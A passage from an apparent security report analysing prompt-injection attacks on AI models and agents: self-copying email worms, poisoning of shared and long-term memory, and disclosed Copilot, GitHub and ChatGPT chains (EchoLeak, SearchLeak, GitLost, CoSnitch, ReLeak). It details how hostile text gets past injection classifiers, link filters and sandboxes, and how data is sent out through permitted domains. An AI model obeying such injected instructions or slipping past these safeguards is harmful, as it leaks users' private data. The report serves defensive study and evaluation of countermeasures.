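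Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8 employees receive an answer based on the contaminated document and 25% of them save it in a new file. The assistant later retrieves 60% of these files, and reuses the false figure from 50% of the files it retrieves. Then

*R* = 8 × 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6

Each round is smaller than the one before, and the outbreak dies out after an average of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 documents that affect later answers, including the first. Readers save two copies for each of these documents, so someone cleaning up would have to find an average of five copies plus the original. More than half of these six documents never misled anyone.

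With 16 readers, *R* is 1.2 and the number of new documents grows each round, reaching about six in the tenth. *R* passes 1 between 13 and 14 readers, so a false figure could spread on a popular subject but not on an obscure one. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them would bring *R* back to 0.6. A company could do that by persuading half of the people who save answers to stop, or by keeping half of the saved answers out of the index.

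An average above 1 does not guarantee continued spread. If each copy leads to a random number of new documents averaging 1.2 (a Poisson distribution), about 69% of outbreaks die out, most of them early. Growth would also slow eventually, because the copies compete for the same *k* places in the prompt and the same employees' questions. Repetition could help a figure spread, however, since a reader who sees it in two memos may take the second as confirmation of the first.

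### An email that copies itself

There is experimental evidence for self-copying instructions. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an email assistant and tested whether a single message could spread from one user's assistant to the next. They called the attack Morris-II, after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

The attacker can only send an email. The recipient's assistant indexes it with the rest of the mail. When the user later asks for a draft, the assistant may retrieve the hostile email, and the model copies its instruction into the draft together with private details from other messages. If the user sends the draft, the next recipient's assistant indexes it and the cycle can repeat. The private details go to the victims' own correspondents rather than to the attacker, because the instruction changes the text of an email but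 not its address.

The researchers gave the assistant the mailboxes of 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails are public, with 50 sent and 50 received messages from each. In 3,000 trials, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote new emails from a subject line, expanded short drafts and replied to messages. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails, it found the hostile email, copied its instruction and leaked data in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts. This happened less often when it wrote from a subject line, which gave it less text to match. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new user about once in every five emails.

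That rate depends heavily on the size of the mailbox. Each mailbox in the study held 101 messages including the worm, so 20 messages picked at random would have included it 20% of the time. In a mailbox of 10,000, a random 20 would include it 0.2% of the time. A worm written to match the victim's usual subjects should do better than chance, but most of the study's worms did not. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it found a worm that opened with a Wikipedia paragraph about Enron 77.1% of the time, and one that opened with friendly greetings only 19.5% of the time. The rate also varied with the embedding model. With 60% of the mailbox retrieved, it ranged from 19.9% with the smallest model to 57.1% with Google's for the Wikipedia version.

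The researchers also tested whether the instruction survived repeated copying by simulating 50 chains of 20 employees, with the worm among the retrieved emails at every step. The model copied the instruction word for word and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh step. By the twentieth, the rate had dropped to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails were in the prompt. With ten emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%. Because the worm was always retrieved, these figures measure how well the text survives copying, and a real chain of 20 steps would be much less likely.

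Retrieving more emails makes the assistant more likely to find the worm, but it makes the leak less accurate. Of the email addresses the model listed, 26% were wrong with ten emails in the prompt and 37% were wrong with 100. The model often made up these wrong addresses from people's names.

Cohen's *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2025), a later version of the study, reports much faster spread, with each infected assistant in the experiment infecting 20 others within one to three days. If that held in practice, users would have to catch and delete the text 95% of the time to bring *R* down to 1. They would have a good chance of noticing it, since the copied instruction and the leaked data both appear in the draft. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could hide the instruction with invisible characters, though the leaked data would remain visible. If the assistant sends replies automatically,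 users can't check them first.

### Detecting the copy

A self-copying instruction has to appear in both the model's input and its output. Cohen and colleagues used this to build a detector called the Virtual Donkey. It compares each draft with the emails in the prompt, using three standard measures of how much wording two texts share, and warns the user if the overlap is suspiciously high. It adds little delay because it doesn't need another language model call.

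In the main test, the detector caught every worm and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless drafts. An office that sends 1,000 assisted emails a day would get about 15 false alarms, and users might soon start to ignore them. The detector remained accurate when the researchers changed the wording of the worm or the harm it caused. It did less well on a different set of emails, Hillary Clinton's from her time as Secretary of State. On those, it scored a random worm above a random harmless draft 79% to 97% of the time, depending on which measures of overlap it used.

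The researchers did not test the detector against an attacker who knows how it works. An instruction that the model rewords at each step might share too little text with the original to trigger a warning. The detector is also of little use against a false fact, because a good answer should repeat figures from its sources.

### From mailboxes to agents

Newer work covers agents, which are assistants that use tools to carry out tasks and often exchange messages with other agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack on agents that keep standing instructions in a file and load it at the start of every session. The attack gets a hostile instruction into that file, and the infected agent then passes the instruction to other agents through shared channels. If another agent does not accept it at once, the infected agent can continue the conversation and try again.

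The main obstacle to the email worm was that its message had to be selected for the prompt from among thousands of others. The agent loads the file whatever the user asks, so the size of the mailbox no longer limits the spread, but each new agent still has to accept the instruction and save it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends this work to worms that spread across different agent platforms, also in controlled research environments.

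### Poisoning a memory that other people use

An attacker who can change an assistant's long-term memory does not need to reach anyone else's system. *MemLineage* (2026) recounts that an early attack, AgentPoison, used direct access to an agent's vector store to place hostile entries there, and that a later attack, MINJA, did not need such access.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack on agents whose users share one memory. These agents save past questions with their reasoning and use the most similar ones as examples when answering new questions. An attacker with an ordinary account asks questions that include a false claim, such as that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent accepts the claim and saves the resulting reasoning. The attacker then shortens the claim in stages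 until the memory holds ordinary-looking questions paired with wrong reasoning. A doctor who later asks about the first patient may receive the second patient's data.

Across a hospital agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, all using GPT-4 or GPT-4o, the hostile reasoning entered the memory in 98.2% of attempts and affected 76.8% of later questions about the target. These averages come from memories with few legitimate entries. The effect of adding more ordinary questions from other users depended on the data.

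| Data | Attack success with 25 ordinary questions | Attack success with 100 ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | 68.9% | 31.1% |
| Hospital records (eICU) | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| Online shop | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar, so legitimate entries about other patients compete with the hostile ones. Even with 100 ordinary questions, the attacker had contributed at least one in eight entries. Reaching that share in a busy hospital would take a great many questions.

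Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack with only two hostile questions. With an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 7% and 0%. Llama still accepted almost all the hostile entries but gave answers about the right patient.

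The attack's success rate rose again, to 38% and 27%, when the attacker asked four hostile questions and the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three. The rise is unsurprising for GPT-4o-mini, because the agent was apparently retrieving its whole memory of six legitimate and four hostile entries. The test also used a single pair of patients and matched questions by spelling instead of meaning. It shows that a few legitimate entries on the same subject can protect an answer, but the memory was too small to show how often hostile entries would outrank legitimate ones among thousands.

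Some attacks need more repetition than a working system might allow. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an attack called Zombie Agents works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, and simply removing duplicates would prevent that.

### Poisoning a memory from outside

An attacker without an account can put text on a web page or in an email and wait for someone's agent to read it. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the language model GPT-OSS-120B. They first checked whether the agent had saved the hostile content, then asked a related question in a new session to see whether the content affected the result.

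The second rate covers only cases where the agent had saved the content, so multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that succeeded from start to finish.

| What the planted text did | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: saved and later had an effect | Hermes: saved | Hermes: saved and later had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to remember something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
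| Made the instruction depend on the user's agreement | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| Repeated a claim so that it seemed important | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| Stated a false fact, with no instruction | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
| Gave a false record of a past success | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |

Planting the same false facts succeeded about 55 times as often on Hermes as on OpenClaw. Hermes is easier to poison because it saves more of what it reads and puts its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, which also helps it remember useful things. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to.

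The false-fact row is the closest evidence on how a claim persists without an instruction, although it covers one agent's memory rather than shared documents. Such claims are also hard to filter out. The best of four injection detectors caught 84% of the texts with explicit instructions or other recognisable patterns, but only 42.5% of the texts without them. In many of the tests, Dash and colleagues put the hostile text directly into the prompt and labelled it as outside data, so the rates don't account for the chance that the agent would never have found it.

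*Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which someone publishes a true statement about one user's preference, and another user's assistant reads it and saves it as its own user's preference. Fact-checking would not catch the error, because the statement is true and the assistant is wrong only about whom it describes.

Other reported rates cover only part of the process. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a study in which one model saved up to 99.8% of the planted memories, and agents took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of the tests in which they retrieved one. The overall chance of success also depends on how often agents retrieve the memories, and it varied greatly with the model and the memory software. In *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memory shifted 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's target across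 ten agents. Entries from other agents or from tools did more harm than entries from users.

### How a poisoned memory renews itself

Testing whether a hostile entry fades or spreads as the agent keeps working takes more than a single follow-up question. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added hostile text to the result of a single tool call, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and chat. They compared five memory systems over sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. In some sequences, the agent started with a memory built from about 48 earlier harmless conversations.

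The researchers distinguish persistence, where the agent retrieves the original hostile entry, from propagation, where later sessions create new hostile entries. For example, an agent that has saved an instruction to send copies of invoices to an outside address might retrieve the instruction, send a copy and then save a record of what it did. The new record also contains the address, so deleting the first entry no longer solves the problem. The researchers excluded retrieved memories from what the agent saved after each session, so old entries could spread only through what the agent said or did.

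All five systems were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. Attack success increased by about 2% to 31% when another language model revised the hostile text to suit each memory system. An operator who finds a hostile entry therefore has to check both where it came from and what the agent wrote in later sessions.

### What people do between the steps

In most of these experiments, software carries out every step. The email worm's chain test treats each draft as sent, and the memory tests use a question chosen to match the poisoned entry. In an organisation, people edit drafts, check figures and throw away most of what they write. These habits each lower *R*, but none of the experiments here measured by how much.

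Editing may also affect the routes differently. An employee who finds a strange block of text in a draft will probably delete it, which stops a self-copying instruction. She has less reason to delete a false but plausible sales figure, and once she has tidied the text around it, a colleague has fewer clues that it came from a hostile document. Checking the figure helps only if she uses an independent source, because the assistant may retrieve the same false document again.

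A company could estimate part of the calculation from its own records without planting anything false. Its logs may show how often employees copy answers into shared files and how often the assistant later retrieves those files. To learn how many errors people catch, the company would have to compare a sample of saved answers with the original sources.

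## Chains disclosed in products, and evidence of real use

Security companies that test commercial products have to get past the vendor's safeguards, whereas researchers who build their own assistant can give it any access they like and make sure it retrieves the planted text. In most of the chains these companies publish, the attacker's text reaches an assistant, the assistant acts on it using access that the attacker lacks, and data leaves the system.

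A vendor that accepts such a report usually gives the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a severity score from 0 to 10. The people who found the flaw normally wait for a fix before they publish, so most readers learn of a chain after it has stopped working.

### EchoLeak: a leak without a click

In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found that it could take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing one of its users. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the case using Aim's publications and adds a timeline.

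The attacker has no account at the company and cannot query its Copilot. He needs only an employee's email address. Copilot searches the employee's mail, files and chats, so the attacker's email can end up in the same prompt as internal documents.

Copilot first has to retrieve the email. A short message on one subject would match few of the employee's questions, so Aim wanted chunks that lay far apart in the index. In a side experiment with an OpenAI embedding model, adding random characters to a text reduced its cosine similarity to the original to as little as 0.7, although a language model should still understand it. Aim did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so it could not tune the email this way. Instead, it wrote one long email covering many workplace subjects, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics.

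Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. Aim's email got past the classifier because it read like a request to the employee and never mentioned an assistant. Ravia adds that such classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real injections are scarce.

In the next link, which Aim calls a scope violation, text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data elsewhere in the prompt without the user's consent. Copilot was what Hardy called a confused deputy. Permission checks did not help because the employee was allowed to see everything Copilot had fetched for her.

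Copilot could not send the data anywhere itself, so Aim had it write the data into a web address inside its answer. A web server's operator can see which addresses visitors request, so a single request would deliver the data. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but the filter missed some less common ways of writing them, so the data would leak if the employee clicked the link.

Aim then replaced the link with an image, because browsers load images without waiting for the user to click. The Copilot page loaded images only from permitted domains, which did not include the attacker's server. SharePoint was permitted, and one of its services would fetch an outside address, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams preview service, also permitted, fetched outside addresses without that condition. The browser contacted Teams, which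 then contacted the attacker's server with the data in the address.

| Link | Trust boundary crossed | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves the email | From an outside sender to the prompt | Injection classifier | The email read like ordinary correspondence |
| The model follows it and picks out internal data | From untrusted text to the employee's access | The employee's permissions | She was entitled to the data |
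| The answer contains an outside address | From the model's output to the chat page | Link filter | It missed some formats |
| The browser requests an image | From the chat page to the network | List of permitted domains | Teams was on the list |
| Teams contacts the attacker | From Microsoft's servers to the attacker's | The list governs only the browser | Teams fetched the address itself |

A reviewer looking at any one of these weaknesses alone could reasonably have given it a low priority. Every classifier misses some injections, and a missed one can do little more than spoil an answer if there is no way to send data out. A gap in the link filter is harmless while nobody outside the company can influence what Copilot writes. Teams has to fetch outside pages to preview them. Together, the weaknesses formed a chain in which the missed email let the attacker decide what Copilot wrote, the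 gap in the filter left the attacker's address in the answer, and the Teams service got the request past the list of allowed domains.

Aim's earlier versions also show that blocking one route in such a chain can leave another open. If Microsoft had closed only the Teams route, attackers could still have used the SharePoint route against employees who accepted the invitation. Even with every image blocked, the plain link would have worked on employees who clicked it.

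"Zero-click" here means only that the employee does not have to open the email or follow a link. She still has to ask Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email. Ravia does not report how often this happens, and in the experiments with the email worm, the rate depended heavily on how much of the mailbox the assistant retrieved.

According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft had begun repairs by April 2025, completed them on its own servers in May and published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* records that Microsoft scored it 9.3, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no victims among its customers.

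Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production AI system, but by their own timeline it was a proof of concept that Aim reported privately. Ravia says EchoLeak completely compromised Copilot's "data integrity", but the attack he describes damages confidentiality. Aim developed a product to protect against scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to present them as a new class of threat. The mechanism is well documented, and Microsoft confirmed that the flaw was real by fixing it and giving it a severity score.

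### SearchLeak: a link instead of a document

The Copilot flaw of June 2026 could be exploited through a link, without a planted document. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the security company Varonis put an instruction inside a link to Copilot's enterprise search. Microsoft intended that part of the link to carry a search query, but Copilot followed it as an instruction from the user. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so filters against fraudulent links were unlikely to stop it.

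When an employee clicked an attacker's link, Copilot searched her mail with her permissions and put what it found in the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text only after the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image. That request went to Bing, a permitted domain, and Bing's image search servers then requested the attacker's address.

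The chain crossed trust boundaries between a stranger's link and the user's own request, between an unfinished answer and the browser, and between Bing and the outside internet. Taler argues that every step was necessary. Without the injected instruction, the attacker could not have placed an image in the answer. A safeguard that acted in time would have made the image harmless, and without Bing the browser would have blocked contact with the attacker. The weaknesses in the display and in Bing are of types that web developers have known about for years. The assistant made them useful to the attacker by searching for the data and writing the address.

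Taler's example takes the title of a single email, which is enough if the title contains a login code. He infers a longer list of possible losses, including salary data and acquisition plans, from the employee's permissions. ThaiCERT, the Thai government's computer emergency team, describes the report as a research demonstration in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* and notes no reports of active exploitation.

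Varonis had earlier found the same entry point in the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack it called Reprompt. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), the safeguards against leaks covered only Copilot's first request, and the attacker's server then sent Copilot further instructions one after another. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. Taler writes that Varonis had expected stronger protection in the enterprise search and was surprised that a link could carry instructions there too.

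### GitLost: a public reply as the exit

EchoLeak and SearchLeak needed a hidden way to send data out because Copilot shows its answers only to the employee. Some agents reply in public, so the attacker can read the answer there.

GitHub, which hosts software projects in public and private repositories, introduced such agents in 2026 under the name Agentic Workflows. They can read and act on issues (requests and fault reports posted on a project). Levi reports in *GitLost* that Noma Security used a public issue to get data from an organisation's private repositories. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow, which started when somebody assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's text, could open the organisation's other repositories, and posted a comment in reply.

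Noma's GitHub issue looked like a request from a sales executive. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, it included a question about a file in a private repository, and the agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a one-word change to the request got past them. Levi describes the theft as silent, although the organisation's staff could also have seen the comment.

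The attacker's text entered the agent's instructions through a public issue. The agent then went from the public project to the private one and exposed a private file in a public comment. No unusual web address appeared, so a filter like Copilot's would have had nothing to remove. The attacker also did not have to compete for a place in the prompt, because this agent read every assigned issue.

According to *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents in software projects, such attacks require private data, untrusted content and outside communication together. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and in MITRE's terms it is a composite. Noma's workflow would have been much safer if it could read only the repository where the issue appeared.

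Sources disagree on whether GitHub fixed the flaw. The Next Web reported that it had no fix in code and that GitHub had not added a warning that Noma proposed for GitHub's documentation. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) states that GitHub patched the flaw but does not explain what changed. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that by November the workflows gave agents read-only access by default and moved writing into separate jobs with their own permissions. These protections depend on how each owner configures the workflow. Read-only access alone would not have prevented GitLost, because the agent only had to read the private file and use a comment function that the workflow's owner had approved.

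### CoSnitch: a theft that could outlast the session

Varonis found its next Copilot flaw, CoSnitch, by questioning the assistant. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Copilot's refusals came with explanations, and the researchers used each one to plan the next question. They eventually learned to build a link that ran an instruction as soon as someone clicked it.

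At first the attacker could obtain only what the user had told Copilot. If the user had connected Copilot to services such as Gmail or Google Drive, the same click could also expose mail and files there. Varonis also found that a web page could plant an instruction in Copilot's long-term memory when the user asked for a summary of the page. According to Varonis, the instruction persisted after a password change, the end of the session and re-registration of the device. Those measures work against stolen logins, which this attack did not involve.

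The link attack makes Copilot treat a stranger's text as the user's request, and it reaches other companies' services through Copilot. The web page attack lets a public page write to a private memory. TechRadar describes a chain of three vulnerabilities, but the web page is a separate way in, and the article does not establish that either attack needs the other. Connecting an app is also an ordinary choice by the user. The parts would form a chain in the strict sense if, for example, the planted memory caused the theft to repeat in later sessions. In the laboratory experiments on memory, agents differed widely in how readily they saved hostile text, so the results can't be used to estimate how readily Copilot would.

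Microsoft rated CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) 8.8. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in mid-August 2026. Varonis found no evidence of abuse.

### ReLeak: the same entry with new exits

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak tested Copilot again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* summarises the team's report of 3 December 2026. The team used AI agents to write and test hostile emails. As with EchoLeak, an email from outside got past Microsoft's injection classifier, and Copilot followed the email's instructions while handling an employee's ordinary request. The team found three ways to get the data out, which it named ReLeak.

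One was an image address that Bing fetched, as in SearchLeak. In another, Copilot created a document with an address containing the data, and Microsoft's background systems requested that address while processing the file. The team reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the request could go out after the conversation had ended, so closing the chat would not have protected the employee.

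The remaining way to get data out was through the sandbox, an isolated environment where Copilot runs code. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but the team found ways around the restriction and had the code send the data directly.

In each case, data passed from the employee's session to a component that Microsoft trusted, and from there to the attacker. The three exits were alternatives, and none depended on the result of another. The team suggested that an attacker could combine them but did not demonstrate all three in one attack.

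EchoLeak's route through Teams was closed by then, but Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in 2025. Varonis used Bing in SearchLeak, and Cato's team used it in a chain that Microsoft closed on 15 November 2026, five months after the SearchLeak disclosure. The published accounts do not show whether both attacks used the same Bing function. Microsoft may have closed one function in June and missed another, or it may have stopped SearchLeak at a different step in the chain and left Bing unchanged.

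Under either explanation, repairing one link may not be enough. If every link is necessary, a vendor can end the attack with one repair and close the case, but the other links remain available to anyone who can find a substitute for the repaired one. ReLeak had one entry and three exits, which made three chains. Closing an exit removed one chain, while reliably stopping Copilot from following instructions in a stranger's email would have removed all three. Cato's team concluded that the old weakness gains more exits as Copilot becomes able to do more, and two of ReLeak's three exits did come from features that create files or run code.

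In ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made the research agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT look for sensitive mail, put its contents in a web address, and visit that address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the request came from the provider's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers might have missed it. The Hacker News describes a later variant, ZombieAgent, which spelled the data out by visiting a series of prepared addresses and could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory.

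### The cases side by side

| Case | Entry | Authority borrowed | Exit | User action | Severity | Repaired | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email from outside | Employee's access to mail and files | Image address, through Teams | A question to Copilot | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | May 2025 | None |
| SearchLeak | Instruction in a Microsoft link | Employee's access to mail and files | Image address, through Bing | One click | 6.5 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | By mid-June 2026 | None reported |
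| GitLost | Public GitHub issue | Workflow's access to private repositories | Public comment | Somebody assigns the issue | Critical (Noma) | Accounts conflict | No case described |
| CoSnitch | Instruction in a Copilot link; web page | User's conversation and connected apps | Attacker's server | One click, or a request to summarise a page | 8.8 | Mid-August 2026 | None found |
| ReLeak | Email from outside | Employee's access to mail and files | Bing, background processing of files, or sandbox | A request to Copilot | 8.6 for the sandbox route | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | None |

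All five chains rely on legitimately granted access, and none involves a stolen password. The repairs took weeks or months. Cato's team reported ReLeak between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico, so Microsoft took 28 to 109 days to fix each route. EchoLeak took about four months to fix. During that time, anyone else who found the chain could have used it against any customer.

The severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, the basic score for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component is

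Score = *I* + *E*, rounded up to one decimal place

where *I* depends on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *E* on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. A serious loss of confidentiality alone gives *I* = 3.60. For a simple attack over the network by someone without an account, *E* is 3.89 if the victim does nothing and 2.84 if the victim has to take part. The totals are 7.5 and 6.5, which are the two scores for SearchLeak.

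Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) confirms that Microsoft and the NVD disagreed over user interaction. Only Microsoft counted the click, which seems the better reading because Taler's attack starts with one. Microsoft also rated the flaw "critical" on its own separate scale, according to The Next Web, so an administrator could find SearchLeak listed as medium, high or critical depending on the source.

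CVSS has no input for how often an attack succeeds. A chain that works once in fifty tries, because the model usually ignores the instruction, can receive the same score as one that always works.

### Why the disclosed chains end in data theft

None of the five chains ends in a denied answer or brings back deleted content. RoyChowdhury and colleagues produced both effects on Copilot, but as separate attacks in a planned test. In the closest product case, Lasso found that Copilot could return code from repositories that were no longer public on GitHub. That case began with an outdated cache rather than a planted document.

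Technical difficulty cannot explain the absence of denial attacks. An attacker who can inject an instruction already has most of what is needed to make the system refuse to answer, because a refusal doesn't require a way to send data out. The handwritten label in the Copilot test was far simpler than EchoLeak. Bringing back deleted content is harder because the attacker has only a short time to do it.

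Severity scoring is probably part of the reason. CVSS gives confidentiality and availability equal weight, so an attack that shut an assistant down completely could also score 7.5. But a blocker document only stops answers on one question or subject, which an assessor would probably call a partial loss of availability. That lowers the score to 5.3, or to 4.3 if the attacker needs an ordinary account, as Eve did. A deleted file that stays readable for three minutes would also score 4.3 if the assessor treated it as a limited disclosure to someone with an account.

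Rewards may push researchers in the same direction. Microsoft paid $48,000 for the report of CVE-2026-32193, in which a document led to code execution on the host beneath Copilot's sandbox, according to Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*. Microsoft rated Lasso's report of cached pages as low severity. Two decisions don't establish a policy, but a researcher who knew of both would have reason to look for sandbox escapes.

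Data theft is also easier to prove than a denied answer. If a secret arrives on the researcher's own server, that proves it leaked. A refusal could be an ordinary failure, so the researcher has to repeat questions with and without the planted text. Vendors also treat index lag as normal operation and may not accept it as a flaw. The lack of disclosed chains that end in denied answers is therefore weak evidence that such chains are hard to build.

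### Injection attempts outside the laboratory

People attempt indirect injection against real projects. Microsoft (2026) began its research on AI agents in software projects after seeing attempts in public GitHub repositories that used workflows from several vendors. In one attempt, someone opened an issue with instructions inside a comment that browsers do not display but the model reads. Another targeted a copy of a large open-source documentation project through a workflow that sorts incoming issues. Microsoft labels it cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a web page run the attacker's code in visitors' browsers.

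The scripting attempt suggests that real attackers may not share security researchers' aims, since it threatens a site's integrity more directly than the secrecy of its data. Microsoft has described elsewhere attempts to plant recommendations in assistants' memory. These are also meant to influence answers, and they don't require a way to send data out.

These observations show that attempts occur, but an attempt in a public issue does not show that the agent obeyed. Calculating a success rate would require counting every attempt that reached an agent and how many of them changed what it did. Attempts found in public repositories are also a poor guide to how many arrive by email, because company mailboxes are harder to search.

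Press coverage can blur the difference between a demonstration and an attack. The web address of a Dataconomy article (2025) refers to attackers who used AI prompts to take code from GitHub repositories. The article itself describes CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat with a severity score of 9.6. The researcher Omer Mayraz discovered the flaw, and GitHub patched it.

Disclosures cannot show how often attempted chains succeed, because researchers publish the ones that work. If a team tests 200 ideas and three succeed, readers will see three successful attacks and no failures. Cato's team had AI agents generate and test its hostile emails, which makes it easy to try many attacks. A chain that rarely succeeds can still be worth fixing, since an attacker who sends 2,000 emails with a 1% success rate would succeed against about 20 people.

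ShadowLeak is the only chain here with a published success rate, which was 100% in repeated controlled tests. If a team succeeded in all of ten tests, for example, the true rate could still be about 70%. The rate would also apply only to the researchers' own mailbox and prompts. In ordinary use, the agent might not retrieve the email at all.

The lack of known victims is also uncertain evidence, because several of these chains leave few signs. EchoLeak's email contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, and ShadowLeak's request never passed through the user's computer. If each successful theft independently had a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that ten thefts would all go undiscovered would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

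Microsoft is better placed than most to look for victims because EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data through its own services, where unusual requests to outside addresses may have left records. Its statement that it knew of no affected EchoLeak customers is therefore stronger evidence than a similar statement from a researcher without those records, though how strong depends on how long Microsoft kept them and what it searched for. The same records could help establish the missing rate if vendors published how many injected emails their classifiers caught, how many they later found had got through, and how many of those led to a request to an outside server.

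## Tests of defences: which link each one breaks

A defender can try to break a chain at five points: limit who adds documents, control what the system retrieves, make the model less likely to obey injected text, restrict what the assistant may do, or close the routes by which data leaves. Each measure helps only against attacks that pass through the point it protects. For example, closing every route out would have stopped EchoLeak, but not Eve's false sales report, which misled Bob without sending any data out.

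### Who may add documents

The earliest defence against a planted document is to keep it out of the index. If Copilot had searched only mail from colleagues, the hostile emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak would never have reached a prompt, but employees could not have asked about customers' messages. A company could instead keep outside documents in a separate index that the assistant searches only on request, so that they seldom share a prompt with internal files. Neither defence would stop Eve, because she is an employee and may share files.

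Human approval before indexing would catch some insiders. The reviewer would need to read the text the system extracts, because an author can hide words from anyone who opens the file normally. The reviewer might still approve Bob's memo, which contains no instructions and comes from a director.

### Permission checks when someone asks

Once a document is in the index, the system has to decide who may receive its contents. It can check the user's permission for each matching document with the source when the user asks, or filter the search by lists of permitted readers copied into the index earlier. Copied lists are faster because the system does not have to contact the source, but they can be out of date.

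Suppose a company's system copies the lists at nine each morning, and a manager withdraws Dan's access to a pay review an hour later.

| Time | Event | Check at the source | Copied list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The system copies the lists | Dan has access | Dan has access |
| Monday 10:00 | The manager withdraws Dan's access | Dan has no access | Dan still has access |
| Monday 10:05 | Dan asks about the pay review | The system leaves the document out | The answer uses the document |
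| Tuesday 09:00 | The system copies the lists again | Dan has no access | Dan has no access |

With the copied list, Dan can still get the contents of the pay review from the assistant for 23 hours after he loses the right to open the file. More frequent crawls shorten this delay only if they also refresh the permissions, which the quick crawls in Microsoft's Copilot connectors do not do.

A check at the source also catches deleted files if the system treats a missing file as a refusal. It can't catch saved answers or merged summaries, or stop a confused deputy.

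This check adds work to each question. If a user may open a share *a* of the matching documents, the system has to check about *k*/*a* of them to fill *k* places in the prompt. Filling five places for a user who may open a tenth of the matches takes about 50 checks. An operator can reduce this number by filtering with the copied list first and checking only the remaining documents against the source. Withdrawing a permission then still takes effect at once, though a newly granted one may have to wait for the next crawl, which is inconvenient but leaks no data.

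The operator also has to decide what the system does when the file server doesn't respond. If the system leaves the document out, a server fault causes denied answers. If it falls back on the copied list, Dan regains his 23 hours of access whenever the server is down, and an attacker who can overload the server can choose when that happens.

### What to do with a suspicious passage

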